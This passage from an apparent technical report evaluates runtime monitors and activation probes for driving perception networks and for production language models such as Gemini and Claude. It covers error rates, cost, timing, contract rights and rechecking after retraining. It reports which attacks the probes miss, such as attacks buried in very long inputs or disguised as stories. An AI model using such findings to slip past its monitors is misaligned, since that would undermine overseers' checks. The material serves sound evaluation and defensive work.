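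A higher threshold also misses more events, so where to set it depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues, who were detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the researchers wanted to avoid blocking ordinary users almost entirely. They counted a false alarm on a harmless question about security as less than half as bad as a missed attack. A tester checking whether a drone had mistaken a bus for a missile launcher would probably choose very different weights.

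### Monitors on perception networks

Yatbaz and colleagues tested their monitor on 6,019 scans from NuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In about 15% of the scans, CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a strip up to 50 metres ahead. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Misses caught | Other scans wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
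| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

A monitor set to catch 95% of misses is right only slightly more often than an alarm that goes off at random, which would be right 15% of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using their monitor alongside other evidence, not as an alarm by itself. It performed better than CenterPoint's own confidence score, whose AUC of 0.436 was worse than guessing. They suggest this is because scans with a miss tend to contain more objects, so CenterPoint is more likely to be very confident about at least one of them.

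The test covered one detector and one dataset, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would work with a different sensor or in a different country. Even within NuScenes, the AUC fell from 0.736 on the drives used to tune the monitor to 0.704 on the test drives.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compared several monitors for a driving system and found that, on one test, two of them improved safety no more than a monitor that raised alarms at random. A random monitor is very easy to include in a test, and without one, a tester might mistake frequent alarms for good detection.

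### Probes on production language models

The laboratories' probes work better, but they detect people trying to misuse a model rather than errors by the model. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the probes Google has deployed on Gemini. The researchers compared a plain probe, which averages its scores over all the tokens, with a new design and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

| Error | Plain probe | New probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
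|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long inputs flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The plain probe, which was trained on short inputs, missed nearly every attack in long ones. Suppose 10 tokens of an attack each score 5, and the 990 harmless tokens around them each score −1. The average over all 1,000 tokens is −0.94, so the plain probe raises no alarm. The new probe learns which tokens to give more weight, averages over ten tokens at a time, and uses the highest average, which here is 5. A probe that relied on the highest scores of single tokens would also catch this attack, but a long input is more likely to contain harmless tokens that score highly. One such probe flagged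 82% of ordinary long inputs.

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources. As this example shows, a probe validated on short test runs may fail on long missions.

Running a probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitoring model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

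Probes take little compute, so they are suitable for a first check. Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of cases with the least certain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic built a similar system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it on a month of real traffic from December 2025. A probe checked every conversation and passed about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores and flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less similar to the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were to each other, which makes the second check useful.

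According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifier system would add about 1% to the computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts to defeat the system. It flagged 0.05% of all queries, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the flags were correct.

Anthropic argues that internal probes are harder to fool than monitors that read only text. Kramár and colleagues' results don't support this as a general rule, since their new probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. An earlier post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reported that a monitor reusing the model's activations slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computation. The post cautioned against taking the result at face value until attackers had tried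 to defeat that particular monitor.

### Timing, weight and power

Instruments can change the behaviour they record. A vehicle that processes 30 images a second has about 33 milliseconds for each. If its network takes 30 milliseconds and copying the activations takes another 5, the vehicle will fall behind or skip images. At 20 metres per second, it travels another metre before it starts to brake if the delay is 50 milliseconds.

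Yatbaz and colleagues report that the final stage of their monitor takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. That figure excludes the time spent copying the activations, summarising them and moving them between processors. Summarising took less than a millisecond on a powerful desktop graphics card, but a vehicle's computer may be much slower. Software that speeds up a network by merging several steps can also keep some activations from reaching the main memory. Developers may have to undo part of the merging to copy them.

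The simplest precaution is to measure response times with the instruments on and off. If the program manager plans to remove the instruments before fielding, testers also need to repeat some tests without them, because the fielded system will have different timing.

Weight, power and cooling matter most on small platforms. Computing a few probe scores needs little extra equipment, but recording every layer may require more storage and faster connections. On a small drone, the extra load shortens the flight.

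### Closed models and rights to the data

Google and Anthropic can put probes on Gemini and Claude because they run the models. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet usually gets only its output and can't attach a hook. The vendor could supply the weights for the customer to run, or run an agreed set of probes and return the scores. A tester who receives only scores still needs to check them by submitting their own labelled inputs, and to know when the vendor changes the model.

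If the vendor refuses both, the customer can still monitor the inputs. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a separate, general-purpose vision model to turn driving images into lists of numbers and flags images that differ from the training data. The method works with any driving network because it doesn't need that network's activations. But it can't show how the network responded to an image, so it can't distinguish harmless unusual images from dangerous ones.

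Having the weights doesn't necessarily give a customer the right to instrument them. A licence may forbid modifying the software or sharing recordings with an independent test organisation. In US defence contracts, the government's rights to software and technical data generally depend on who paid for the development, and commercial software usually comes with the vendor's ordinary licence. A buyer who wants internal data for testing is therefore in the strongest bargaining position before signing. The contract needs to settle who may instrument the network, who keeps the recordings and who may see them. It also needs to cover advance notice of changes to the model and access to the labelled examples used to build any probe, since nobody can recheck the probe without those examples.

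### Rechecking after retraining or compression

Retraining a network can break a probe even if the network still gives the right answers. Suppose a network represents launch tubes as the activations (1, 0), and a probe with weights (1, 0) gives them a score of 1. After retraining, the network might represent them as (0, 1), with its later layers adjusted to match. The network would identify launch tubes as well as before, but the old probe would give them a score of 0. Tests of the network's output alone would not detect this failure.

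This failure is easy to miss because an image without launch tubes would also score 0. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would probably fail more noticeably, since many ordinary activations would now fall outside its boxes and set off alarms.

Compression can cause smaller errors. Developers often round a network's weights so that it fits on a smaller computer, and this shifts the activations slightly. If launch tubes used to produce a total of 3.1 and the threshold is 3, a drop of 0.2 is enough for them to go undetected. Developers may also train a smaller network to imitate the original. The smaller network may have different layers, so it will need new probes.

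After any such change, the developers can run the old and new networks on the same labelled inputs and compare the scores. If the scores differ, the developers need to retrain the probe and set a new threshold, using different data for each. They then need to measure the error rates on a third set collected under the conditions of use. They also need to repeat any intervention that showed the network relied on the concept, and measure the timing again.

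Retraining a probe can change its error rates, even if the design and data stay the same. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points and found that the error could vary substantially from one starting point to another. The old probe's error rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for the new one.

A fielded system can also test itself each time it starts, by running a few stored inputs and comparing the probes' scores with the expected ones. This would catch a probe attached to the wrong version of the network, but not a change in the outside world, such as snow or a new type of launcher. To detect such a change, testers need newly labelled examples from the field.

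### Signals that testers can use now

The most dependable signals are the ones engineers designed into the system, such as the object classes and predicted paths in Uber's log, and developers can record these now.

Probes are usable when people can label plenty of examples and the probe is tested under the conditions in which it will be used. A probe for launch tubes meets the first requirement, because an analyst can check a photograph for them. It could flag reports for an analyst to review, or help explain a mistake afterwards. Before using it to block reports automatically, the developers would need to measure its false-alarm rate on realistic missions, and probably add a second check with different weaknesses.

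Unfamiliarity scores can help people decide which recordings to look at first. The evidence from perception networks is too weak to justify stopping a vehicle based on such a score alone.

Dictionary items, attribution graphs and written descriptions of activations are still better suited to the laboratory. They can suggest tests, such as comparing buses with and without luggage on the roof. Using them as alarms would require knowing their error rates under the conditions of use, which few researchers have measured. Using them to explain why the drone reported the bus is further from practical use, because nobody can check the explanation independently.
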